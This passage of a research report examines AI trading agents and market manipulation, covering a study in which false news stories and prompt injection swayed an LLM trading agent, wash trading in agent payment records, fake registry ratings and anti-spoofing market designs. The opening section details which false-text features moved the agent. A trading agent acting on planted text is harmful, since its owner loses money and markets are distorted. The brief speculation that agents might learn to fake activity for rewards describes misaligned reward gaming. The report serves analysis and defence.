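The last row covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The agent mostly resisted it. False news worked much better, presumably because the agent's job was to react to news. Two false stories of about 30 words changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks every time. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

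When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or a "BREAKING" tag from a text that had always worked, its success rate dropped to zero, although the claim was the same. So the agent distinguished between reports using features that anyone can add to a text.

The effect of the invented indicators also depended on what the agent had planned to do. They changed 91% of decisions when it had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. In a separate test of particular kinds of event, 87% of the changed decisions were exactly what the false text was meant to cause. Most of the others were purchases cancelled after bad news, which would also suit a sender who wanted the price to fall.

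On average, a successful text led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. A sender could therefore sell a share short, post a false report and buy the share back after the agents had sold. People wrote all the texts in this study, so it shows what a sending agent could exploit but not that any agent has tried.

The agent had no tools, so it couldn't check whether anyone else was reporting the arrest. An agent that ignored such reports would also miss the true ones. A person reading a single feed might do no better. In April 2013, hackers falsely reported explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion of market value within three minutes.

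Using a better model helped only partly. With GPT-4o, some of the weaker kinds of false text stopped working, but specific news claims still changed 93% of decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones might resist false text better. The false text succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated the decision, and 9% of the time when the other agents reported to a central one.

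### Why similar agents move together

Suppose 1,000 people own trading agents, and each agent independently has a 62% chance of reacting to a false report. About 620 will react to each report. If the agents are identical copies with the same information, nearly all will react to some reports and almost none to others. The average number of agents reacting is the same, but the largest reactions involve more agents. A sender can also test reports on a copy of the agent to find out in advance which ones work.

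Wang and Saxena's results fit the second picture fairly well. Their agent gave the same answer almost every time it saw the same text. In the test of particular events, nearly half of the event-stock pairs succeeded on every attempt.

Real owners' agents will differ more than this, since they run on different models with different instructions, and some will be about to buy a share that others don't follow. This variety should make the agents move together less, because an agent's starting position strongly affected its reaction. It may not help much against the two strongest texts, which worked whatever the agent had planned.

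The effect on prices also depends on how heavily the stock is traded. A thousand accounts that each put in $16,000 would together trade $16 million. That is very little for Apple, whose daily trading volume is billions of dollars, but it could move a small company's share price a lot.

### Evidence that language models herd less than people

Experiments at the Federal Reserve seem to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models the same decisions that people had faced in classic laboratory studies of herding. Participants in those studies trade an asset one after another. Each has a private clue about the asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. Participants herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the others.

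The language models relied mainly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by imitation. They also found that explicitly instructing the models to maximise profit could make them herd when following others was the profitable choice.

A trading agent that trusts its own information more than other people's trades is a poor target for speculators who push a price up to attract followers. Its instructions still matter, because anyone can tell a language model to follow trends, as Wang and Saxena did.

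The herding experiments are much less reassuring about false news. Each participant in them has its own clue, so agents that rely on their clues will often disagree. Agents that read the same feed have the same clue. If that clue is false, relying on it can lead them all to make the same trade, even if they pay no attention to one another.

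## Transaction records from markets where agents trade

Software agents already buy data and services from one another, and public blockchains record many of their payments. These records cover hundreds of millions of real transactions, far more than any experiment. But they identify only accounts, and anyone can open an account or let a program run it.

### Paying for one web request

Most of these payments use x402, a standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets a program pay for a single web request. Firecrawl, for example, collects text from websites for other programs and charges one cent per query, according to Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. A purchase works like this:

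1. A program asks Firecrawl's server for the text of a website.
2. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a web code that hardly anyone had used before, along with its price and the account to pay.
3. The program signs a permission to move one cent of USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, out of its account. It then repeats the request with the permission attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
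5. The server returns the text.

The blockchain records only the transfer in step 4: which account paid, which account received the money, how much and when. It doesn't record what the program asked for or whether the server replied.

Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a payment leaves the same kind of record whether it comes from an LLM agent that decided it needed a text, a script that fetches the text every hour, or an engineer testing whether the server can cope with a thousand paid requests. A payment from a seller's second account to its first also leaves the same kind of record.

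The usual signs of wash trading are little help in identifying it among agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that honest agents also run automatically, make frequent payments and pay the same round amount each time. Many even share a single source of funds, because some companies manage wallets for all their customers' agents.

### From $24 million to $1.6 million

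Many published totals don't separate these cases. Dune, an analytics company, identifies x402 payments mainly by their facilitator and labels them as commerce with "high" confidence. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Economic Infrastructure Research Report* put x402's annual rate at $600 million by the end of 2025. That is $50 million a month, about as much as Ling and colleagues counted on the Base and Solana blockchains in more than nine months.

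Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, based on x402's own website. Data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million on the blockchain. An analyst at Artemis, another analytics company, then removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or moved money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

The filter for fakes therefore explains only a small part of the drop. Levine doesn't say where the other $21 million went, but Ling and colleagues show how much depends on what counts as an x402 payment. On Base, the same 280 days yield three very different totals:

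- $42.3 billion for all USDC transfers sent by accounts that had ever relayed a payment of this type
- $772 million for all transfers made with the kind of signed permission that x402 uses
- $44.1 million for transfers that used such a permission and went through a known x402 facilitator.

*x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026) reports a longer series from Artemis, whose filter classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day. Artemis keeps the filter's detailed rules secret so that projects can't evade them, so outsiders can't check them either.

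Jun then examined a sudden rise in activity on the Polygon blockchain. In the second half of January, 30 new wallets made 92% of the roughly 2.1 million payments. Nearly all the payments were for exactly one cent and went to the same account, which serves AIsa, a platform that sells data to agents. The wallets started together on 18 January, each made about 3,800 payments a day, and largely stopped together around 1 February.

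One operator probably controlled all 30 wallets. Jun thinks the operator may have been inflating its numbers, testing the system, or collecting data on a schedule. Artemis had classified about 2.2 million Polygon transactions from those two weeks as real, so its filter must have let most of these payments through. The payments totaled only about $19,000.

### TRM Labs looks for agents

Hodge, who works for the blockchain payment monitoring company TRM Labs, instead asks how much of the genuine commerce comes from agents. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. After he removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

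He then applied two tests. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. The permissive test classifies 7.5% of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) as agentic, and the strict test classifies 0.6% (about $150,000) that way.

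The true share could lie outside this range. An agent that buys only from Firecrawl always pays one cent, so it fails both tests. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may exclude many real agents. A script that buys different things from two sellers for several months would pass both.

### Where the money came from and went

The most detailed study, by Ling and other university researchers, covers 136.7 million payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. They linked accounts into groups by tracing where payers got their money and where recipients sent it.

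| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: both accounts belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

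The largest source of internal payments was lnpay, whose website presents it as AIsa's payment gateway. One account gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets then paid lnpay 31.6 million times, and 98% of the roughly $416,000 it received went back to the account that had funded the wallets. This makes the Polygon payments to AIsa look more suspicious, but Ling and colleagues point out that a company that manages its customers' wallets might also record their genuine purchases as transfers between its own accounts.

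Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine commerce on Base was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The higher figure includes everything they couldn't show to be fictitious, while the lower one is limited to unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Even some of those payments may be fake, since two accounts can have the same owner without any visible link.

The catalogue makes the market look larger than it is. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 different recipients, and just 249 of those had ever earned at least $10.

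Faking these payments cost their makers almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. A second sampling method put the total at $143,000. Public websites ranked services by their number of payments, and several projects cited payment activity to promote their own tokens.

The largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Daily payments then fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the data. But some of the biggest groups of wallets were also shutting down that month, so Ling and colleagues can't say how much of the fall the fee caused.

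Payment timing was another clue. Accounts that paid services in the catalogue were usually much busier at some times of day than others, while the fictitious payers paid at almost the same rate around the clock. This difference probably separates demand that follows people's working hours from demand that doesn't, so it would be less useful for recognising an agent that works on its own through the night.

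Another study, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), interprets similar records more favourably. It counts 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days and describes a market "centered on repeated, fine-grained service exchange". But lnpay's 337 wallets also produced many small, repeated payments, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that anyone was buying a service.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Business | What was removed | What remained |
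|---|---|---|---|
| Levine, using Artemis's filter | Venture capital (a16z crypto) | Self-payments and circular flows | $1.6 million of about $3 million in 30 days |
| Jun, using Artemis's filter | Crypto research (Four Pillars) | "Gamed" transactions, by undisclosed rules | 36% of transactions on average |
| Hodge | Payment monitoring (TRM Labs) | Self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers | $25.62 million of $52.7 million |
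| Ling and colleagues | University research | Fictitious payments; internal ones too under a stricter reading | $20.3 million of $44.1 million, or $12.8 million under the stricter reading |

The estimates cover different periods and blockchains. They also use different measures, since Artemis's 64% refers to the number of transactions, while Hodge measures dollars. In Ling and colleagues' data, fictitious and internal payments together make up 85% of the count but only 71% of the value, because many were tiny.

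The filters also catch different schemes. With 337 paying wallets, lnpay would pass Hodge's requirement of ten buyers. Ling and colleagues linked those wallets by tracing money that moved outside x402, when the funder first supplied the wallets and when lnpay sent the money back.

The companies' commercial interests may affect how they present their results. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies and would benefit if agent payments grew, yet Levine published a figure far below the headline one. He also argues that the big firms building on x402 are betting on its future size. TRM Labs sells compliance monitoring, and Hodge ends the article by saying that agents' payments will need it. Artemis benefits if people think raw totals need filtering. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to estimates with a published method.

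### Virtuals pays agents for activity

The payer usually earns nothing directly from an x402 payment, but Virtuals, the platform where agents sell services to one another, rewards recorded sales.

*Virtuals Protocol Is Building GDP for Machines*, an enthusiastic article by Noda for a company that sells blockchain services, explains how a sale works. One agent posts a job and another agrees to do it. A program holds the buyer's money until a third agent checks the work, then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. This protects strangers from each other, but if one person owns both the buyer and the seller, the work may pass the check even though nobody wanted it.

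The platform publishes a total called "agentic GDP", which had reached $479 million by March 2026. Noda also reports 1.77 million completed jobs and $1.16 million in total agent revenue, which works out to about $270 of agentic GDP and 66 cents of revenue per job. Agentic GDP must therefore include much more than what agents charge. It may count the value of the assets they handle, such as the full $1,000 when an agent charges a few cents to exchange $1,000 of one token for another.

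The revenue figures are uncertain too. The Bitcoin Street Journal reported $2.8 million in revenue for the second round of rewards alone, which had ended by 10 March. A later article, *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It*, cites about $4.5 million from 2.5 million jobs.

These reports allow a rough estimate of when buying from one's own agent would have been profitable. According to the research firm Blockworks, 60% of job fees go to the agent's team and 30% to buying back the agent's own token. If those fees are the full price of a job, an owner who spends a dollar on her own agent gets 60 cents back directly. She may recover up to 30 cents more through a higher token price, so the fake sale costs her between 10 and 40 cents.

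The first round paid out roughly 50 cents for each dollar of revenue, which would more than cover this cost. The second paid about $200,000 in total, or 7 cents per dollar, which would be too little to cover it. These figures are averages, since the platform used a score to decide who received what. Owners had another possible reason to fake sales. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals unveils $1M/month incentive program for ACP-integrated builders* (2026) reported that the programme required them to issue a token through Virtuals. A high place on the platform's leaderboard could attract buyers for that token.

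The user degenpepe7, who runs a rival dashboard, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub about the leaderboard, in a post titled *Add wash trading detection*. The user divided each agent's number of distinct buyers by its number of transactions, counting a ratio below 0.03 as wash trading and one from 0.03 to 0.1 as suspicious. About 90% of some 657 active agents fell into one of these two groups.

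This ratio is a crude test. An honest agent whose 100 customers each buy 50 times has a ratio of 0.02 and counts as a wash trader, while a faker who spreads 1,000 purchases over 300 accounts has a ratio of 0.3 and counts as legitimate. Some of the agents with the most revenue had thousands of transactions but only one or two buyers, according to degenpepe7, which is more convincing evidence of wash trading.

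A copy of the complaint from March 2026 shows no reply. That month, the platform announced a scoring change similar to the one degenpepe7 had requested, but there is no evidence that the complaint prompted it.

RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings* suggests a much broader market, with 27,441 accounts hiring agents and 2,091 providing work. RNWY, which markets itself on its trust scores for agents, concludes that demand far exceeds supply, but one person can open many buyer accounts. A single provider also accounts for 1.38 million of the 3.23 million jobs, though RNWY thinks it is probably a popular utility. The job figures include all jobs that buyers created, whether or not anyone completed them.

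### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

An agent that doesn't trust sales counts could look at ratings instead. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries that give agents an identity and let others rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers its use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May.

Any account except the one that owns an agent can rate it, without having bought anything. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one USDC payment of the type that x402 uses.

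To look for false identities, Xiong and colleagues found out which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers who shared a first funder, then recalculated the agents' scores without them:

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Flagged reviewers | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
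| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner, because an exchange or a wallet company can fund many unrelated customers. But Xiong and colleagues found other signs of coordination. The largest groups worked through many agents in turn, reusing the same scores and labels.

It is less clear that these reviewers were trying to make agents look good. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some reviewers may have been attacking rivals, and others may have been automated services that check whether agents are online or risky.

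Changing a score is easy because the registry's own summary is a plain average and accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one new rating can move the average to any target t if its value is

(n + 1)t − nm

An agent with four ratings that average 80 can raise its average to 90 with one rating of 130. If the registry limited ratings to 100, it would need four ratings of 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent.

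Xiong and colleagues note that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Still, 70 cents is a small amount to gain. They didn't test whether false ratings had won any agent more business.

Registration is also weak evidence that an agent exists, although Hodge counts it as one sign in the strict test. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed a service. Many of the rest were empty placeholders.

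### Agents that learned and owners who gave orders

These records show that false or empty activity is common where activity brings rewards or attention, but not whether an agent learned to produce it or an owner ordered it. If a learning agent discovered that paying itself raised its sales count, its payments would look the same as those of a script written to do the same thing.

Some details suggest central planning, though they don't rule out learning. The wallets that paid lnpay started with identical sums, and the three self-paying wallets stopped within two seconds of one another. Simple scripts would explain both facts, but an owner could also have funded a group of learning agents equally and switched them all off at once. Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent.

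Virtuals comes closest to the missing experiment described earlier, in which an agent with an ordinary task earns a bonus for a number it can fake. But its public records don't include the agents' instructions or their reasons for choosing a customer. To learn these, an investigator would need the owner's messages, the program's code and the agent's logs, much as the SEC needed Athena's emails to learn what its staff intended.

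## Market rules that make false signals costly

A market operator can rarely see an agent's instructions or its owner's messages, but it sets the rules that determine how much a false record costs and earns. These rules work the same way whether the owner ordered the faking or the agent learned to do it on its own. Nearly all of them also burden honest traders, and several work only if the operator knows which accounts have the same owner.

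### Rewards smaller than the fee

The most direct rule is to pay less for a recorded trade than a faker loses by making it. Suppose a platform charges a fee of f on each dollar traded, later returns a fraction r of the fee as discounts or tokens, and also pays a reward of w per dollar of volume. Each dollar of fake volume then earns

w + rf − f

so faking loses money whenever w is less than (1 − r)f, the part of the fee that the trader never gets back. If the fee is 1% and the platform returns half of it, the reward has to stay below half a cent per dollar. A faker is on both sides of the trade, so f and w must include both sides' fees and rewards.

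Refunds can be hard to spot. On Virtuals, much of a job's fee goes back to the agent's team and its token, so the deterrent to an owner hiring her own agent may be as little as 10 cents per dollar spent.

A shared reward pool breaks the rule when honest volume is low. In the earlier $100,000 example, each dollar of the $5 million in honest volume earned about 2 cents and cost 1 cent in fees. If the platform capped the reward at 0.9 cents per dollar, a faker would lose a tenth of a cent on every dollar traded. But the platform would gain most from the cap, and honest traders would receive only $45,000 in total, less than the $70,711 they got when they shared the whole pool with one faker.

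A platform that follows this rule can return most of its fee but no more, so it can't use volume rewards to attract traders to an empty market. It would have to pay for something other than volume.

### Paying for what someone else gives up

A record is worth rewarding if an independent party gave something up to produce it. Whether profit is a good measure of this depends on which accounts are counted. In the earlier example of an agent selling a $1 service, an honest sale shows a profit of 35 cents. If the agent buys from itself and provides nothing, its selling account shows a profit of 95 cents, and the loss of the 5-cent fee appears only when the buying account is included. An owner who knows every account the agent can use can therefore safely reward it for total profit, but a platform that sees only the selling account can't.

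An exchange can also pay market makers for keeping bids and offers close to the best price. Anyone can trade against these quotes, so market makers take a risk to earn the reward. They could try to avoid that risk by cancelling whenever a trade seems likely, so the exchange should count only quotes that stay in the book for some minimum time. In a quiet market, even those quotes may cost them very little.

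### Blocking self-trades

An exchange can easily stop an account from trading with itself. When a new order would match a standing order from the same account, the exchange cancels one or both.

The exchange's choice of which order to cancel affects other traders. Suppose a firm's program offers to sell 500 shares at $10.02, and another trader's offer of 300 at the same price is next in the queue. The firm's second program then bids for 800 at $10.02. If the exchange cancels the new bid, the other trader misses a sale. If it cancels the firm's old offer instead, the other trader sells his 300 shares, but the firm's 500 publicly displayed shares are no longer on offer.

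In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, this block and other checks together reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. The block's main weakness is that a faker can open a second account, as wash traders on Polymarket seem to have done.

To block trades between accounts with the same owner, the exchange has to know who owns each account. It could infer this from shared funding, as researchers do, but wrongly linking two customers would make it refuse a genuine trade, rather than just make an estimate slightly wrong.

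### Bidding under two names

False identities can also distort a price without any false sale. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions in which people can bid for packages of goods. It begins with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which allocates the goods to maximize their total value to the bidders. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part. If everyone has only one name, nobody can do better than to bid honestly.

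Suppose Alice values each of two goods at $7 and the pair at $14. Bob wants only the pair and values it at $12. If Alice bids under one name, she wins both goods and pays $12, the value Bob loses because of her bid.

Now suppose Alice bids $7 for the first good as "Ann" and $7 for the second as "Amy". Without Ann, the pair would go to Bob, who would get $12 of value. With Ann present, the only other winner is Amy, who gets $7 of value. Ann therefore pays the difference, $5, and by the same calculation so does Amy. Alice gets the same goods for a total of $10.

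Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for packages can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make it best for everyone to bid honestly under one name. Their argument works as follows with these numbers:

1. Suppose Ann and Amy really are two people. They should win, because $14 is more than Bob's $12. Either would still win with a bid just above $5, so the auction can't charge either of them much more than that. If it did, she would do better to bid less than her true value.
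2. Alice can always pose as Ann and Amy, so the auction can't charge her much more than $10 when she bids honestly for both goods.
3. Carol values each good at $5.50 and the pair at $11. She should lose to Bob. But if she claims to value them as much as Alice does, she gets both for about $10 and gains about $1. Honesty is therefore not her best strategy.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is safe from false names, however, if an extra bidder always adds less value the more bidders there already are. This is true, for example, when the items are identical and each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

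When some bidders need a package, protecting an auction against false names can reduce the value it creates. The auctioneer could sell the two goods only as a pair, to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Extra names would then be useless, since another bid can only raise the price. But if Ann and Amy are real people, each bids $7 and loses to Bob, so the goods create $12 of value instead of $14. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) lists less crude designs that false names can't exploit. Yokoo and colleagues showed that any such design for packages must sometimes fail to give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

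This matters for some plans for agent markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among AI agents. An agent may well need a package, such as a dataset and the computing time to analyse it, and a rival may be able to create new names for almost nothing.

### Limiting the weight of a trade

A benchmark's administrator can decide how much each trade counts, even though it can't stop people from trading at odd prices. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, look for the best weights when some traders hold contracts tied to the benchmark. The administrator sees only each trade's price and size, and gives a trade of size s the weight f(s).

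Suppose a trader's contracts gain R dollars for each dollar added to the benchmark. If she makes a trade of size s at a price that is too high by z, she gains R × f(s) × z on the contracts. The bad price costs her γ × s × z, where γ measures how expensive such distortion is. She therefore manipulates if some trade size satisfies

R × f(s) > γs

A benchmark is easier to manipulate if small trades count as much as large ones. Imagine an oil benchmark that averages 100 trades equally, with an average size of 100 barrels, and let γ be 1. A trader with contracts on 50,000 barrels buys a single barrel for $1 too much. She loses $1 on the barrel, but moves the benchmark by 1 cent and gains $500 on her contracts. If the benchmark weighted trades by volume, her barrel would count for one ten-thousandth of the total and her contracts would gain only $5. She would still profit, because her contracts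 cover five times as much oil as the whole day's trading. With contracts on fewer than 10,000 barrels, she would lose money.

In Duffie and Dworczak's best design, a small trade's weight is proportional to its size, so a tiny trade has almost no influence. For larger trades, the weight rises more and more slowly until it is nearly flat. This limits the damage from traders who have so much at stake that they will manipulate anyway. Otherwise, they would make the largest trades and dominate the average.

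The best design often tolerates some manipulation. When all trades are honest and equally informative, equal weights give the most accurate benchmark, and changing them to deter manipulators makes it less accurate. In one example with ten traders, weights that deter everybody from manipulating give a mean squared error of about 0.167. The best weights reduce it to about 0.160, although each trader then has a one-in-five chance of being a manipulator.

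Traders can exploit the flat part by splitting their trades. If the weight stops rising at 100 barrels, a trader who splits a 1,000-barrel purchase into ten equal trades gets ten times the influence. Duffie and Dworczak's main design assumes that the administrator combines all of a trader's transactions first. They show that if the administrator can't detect splitting, its best choice is the ordinary volume-weighted average, which has no cap on weight and which many futures exchanges already use.

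No set of weights can fully protect a benchmark when the linked contracts are much larger than the market it measures. Duffie and Dworczak cite an estimate of $200 trillion of contracts linked to LIBOR, while the market for the underlying loans was tiny. The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), a summary of their work, points out that the administrator can collect more trades by averaging over a longer period. But someone who needs to insure against the price at four o'clock may not want the average for the whole afternoon.

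### One trade at $12

Duffie and Dworczak's weights don't depend on price, so a large trade at an absurd price counts as much as an equally large one at a sensible price. Some benchmarks instead give outliers less weight.

Suppose nine people sell a token at $9.98, $9.99, $9.99, $10.00, $10.00, $10.00, $10.01, $10.01 and $10.02, which average exactly $10. A manipulator then adds one trade at $12.

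| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10.00 | $10.20 |
| Median, the middle price | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest price | $10.00 | $10.0025 |

A manipulator can adapt to the median, although it looks clearly better here. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the best benchmark depends on what it costs to move a price. Suppose nine markets all quote $10 and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark to $10.05. She can move all nine prices by 5 cents, or only some of them.

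If the cost of moving each price is the square of the distance in cents, large moves are very expensive. Her cheapest way to raise the mean by 5 cents is to raise all nine prices by 5 cents, which costs 9 × 25 = 225. To raise the median by the same amount, she needs to move only five of them, which costs 125, so the mean is harder to push.

If she instead pays a flat $1 for each price she moves, however far, she can raise the mean for $1 by moving one price 45 cents. To raise the median, she still has to move five prices, which costs $5. Hernando-Veciana proves that the mean is best when there are only costs of the first kind, and the median is best when there are only flat costs. When both kinds of cost matter and the markets start at the same price, a trimmed mean is best, and it should leave out more prices as the flat costs become more important.

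Flat costs are common on blockchains, where a trader pays a network fee for each transaction and may be able to borrow very large sums briefly. This may explain why blockchain benchmarks often use the median, while traditional ones often use the mean. Hernando-Veciana describes one large manipulation, in which a trader on the lending platform Mango Markets spent $10 million pushing up the price of a token, borrowed over $116 million against its inflated value and defaulted.

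A robust average is also slow to reflect real news. If an announcement a minute ago raised the token's true value to $12, the median won't move until about half of the prices reflect the new value.

### Closing auctions and limits on contracts

If the last trade of the day sets a benchmark, a trader may need only one small purchase to move it. A closing auction sets the price from everyone's orders at once, so she has to outweigh all the other orders. Athena showed that an auction isn't enough to prevent manipulation when its price stays close to the last ordinary trade and the exchange announces imbalances in advance. An exchange could announce less about the imbalances, but honest traders would then find it harder to fill them.

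The exchange can also limit how many shares a trader's contracts cover. In the earlier example, a trader with a contract on 10,000 shares could earn $5,000 by pushing the settlement price. Her profit grows with the square of the contract's size, so a limit of 2,000 shares reduces it to $200, which may be too little to justify the risk of being caught. The limit also stops an honest investor with 10,000 shares from insuring all of them, and a manipulator who can open five accounts can still earn the full $5,000.

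### Trading in batches

Spoofers depend on cancelling their false orders before anyone accepts them. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed a change that makes this harder, although their aim was to end wasteful races between fast traders. Their exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at one price. Suppose three people each bid for one share, at $10.03, $10.01 and $9.99, and three others each offer one, at $9.98, $10.00 and $10.02. Two shares change hands at a single price between $10.00 and $10.01, regardless of which orders arrived first.

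Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, tested spoofing in a simulated market of this kind. Their spoofer keeps 200 false bids just below the best bid and replaces them whenever the best bid changes. Some of the other traders learn from published prices and trades. These are the average gains in a market with 200 traders and an unstable share value:

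| | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Traders when nobody spoofs | 6,420 | 6,417 |
| Other traders when one spoofs | 6,049 | 6,739 |
| The spoofer | 6,664 | −20,796 |
| False orders that traded | 3.2 | 1,457.3 |

In continuous trading, the spoofer sees each price change immediately and moves her bids to keep them from trading. In the batch market, the published prices don't change until the auction, and by then somebody may have sold to her. Liu and colleagues let traders in the 200-trader markets choose their strategies, and the traders spoofed 18% to 29% of the time under continuous trading and never under batch auctions. When batch lengths were random, even more false orders traded and the spoofer lost more.

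However, the spoofer's method suits continuous trading. A spoofer designed for batch trading might place its bids lower, where they would be less likely to trade, and perhaps still mislead some traders. Liu and colleagues also found that spoofing cut the batch market's efficiency, the share of possible gains that traders achieved, from 77% to 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the other traders' higher gains, but it suggests that batch trading may hurt a spoofer without fully protecting the market.

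Most people lose nothing from the delay. In his slides, Budish (2016) calls such intervals "very fast, but a long time for a computer". The effect on trading costs is less certain. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) finds that batch auctions beat continuous trading when nobody has private information, but that otherwise the comparison depends on the details of the design.

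A smaller change is to delay each market order by a random amount. A spoofer who is ready to sell then has to leave her false bids in the book longer than she would like. Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko describe a simulation in *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) in which the delay made spoofing less attractive without harming the market's overall quality. They stress that the result applies only to the kind of market they simulated.

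Charging for cancelled orders would target spoofers more directly, but it would also affect honest traders, who cancel constantly. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman cite an older estimate that traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, and that half of all orders lasted less than a second. A market maker charged for each cancellation might quote less generous prices or leave the market.

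### Hiding part of the order book

Wang and colleagues propose hiding the best prices on each side of the order book. Their simulated market includes traders who use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid at each price is to succeed. If 200 bids at $9.99 go unfilled, these traders conclude that they must bid more than $9.99. A spoofer can exploit this by placing the 200 bids herself.

Suppose the three best bids are $10.00, $9.98 and $9.95, and the exchange hides the first. The spoofer has to place her false bids below $9.98 for them to be visible and fairly safe from being filled. Other traders learn only that bids below $9.98 go unfilled, which does little to push the price up.

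Hiding prices also harms the traders who learn from the order book, and fewer of them used the book when four prices were hidden. Wang and colleagues therefore let both the spoofer and the other traders adjust their strategies. When the share's value was fairly stable, traders did better with one or two prices hidden than with the full book visible. When the value changed a lot, hiding even one price made them worse off, because the hidden orders were often out of date by the time they became visible.

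A spoofer can search for hidden bids by placing single-share bids at higher and higher prices. With one hidden price and moderate changes in value, a spoofer who started with the smallest price step had to allow herself five to nine probes at a time before probing improved her profit. With larger steps, she needed fewer probes but made more unwanted purchases. Wang and colleagues conclude that probing isn't worth the effort and risk.

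An exchange has to be careful about which prices it hides. Spoofers on the Korea Exchange exploited the fact that it hid prices far from the market, whereas Wang and colleagues' design hides the prices nearest to the market.

### A deeper market

More genuine orders can also weaken the effect of false ones. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market with 24 ordinary traders, a spoofer and a market maker who posts up to eight bids and eight offers. The researchers created nine markets, from very liquid to very illiquid, by varying how close the market maker's orders were to the share's true value and to one another. In each market, the spoofer placed 200 false bids and one genuine offer. The researchers searched for the offer price that earned the spoofer the most, and also trained a reinforcement-learning trader to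 choose the price.

The spoofer's best method depended on liquidity. In the most liquid market, the spoofer did best by offering a share at 10 price steps above its estimated value and selling often, much like an ordinary trader. In the least liquid market, it did best at 140 steps above, selling less often but making much more on each sale. The traders who learned from the order book lost far more in the least liquid market.

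The market maker's offers protect the other traders in two ways. They show that shares are available near the true value, which counteracts the impression left by the false bids. They are also cheaper than the spoofer's offer, so buyers accept them first.

Liquidity reduced the spoofer's profit, but every version of the spoofer still made money in all nine markets. The learning version doesn't show that such a trader would discover spoofing on its own, because Gu and colleagues had built the false bids into its actions. The earlier simulation by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues treats liquidity as helping a spoofer, because it lets her trade more quickly.

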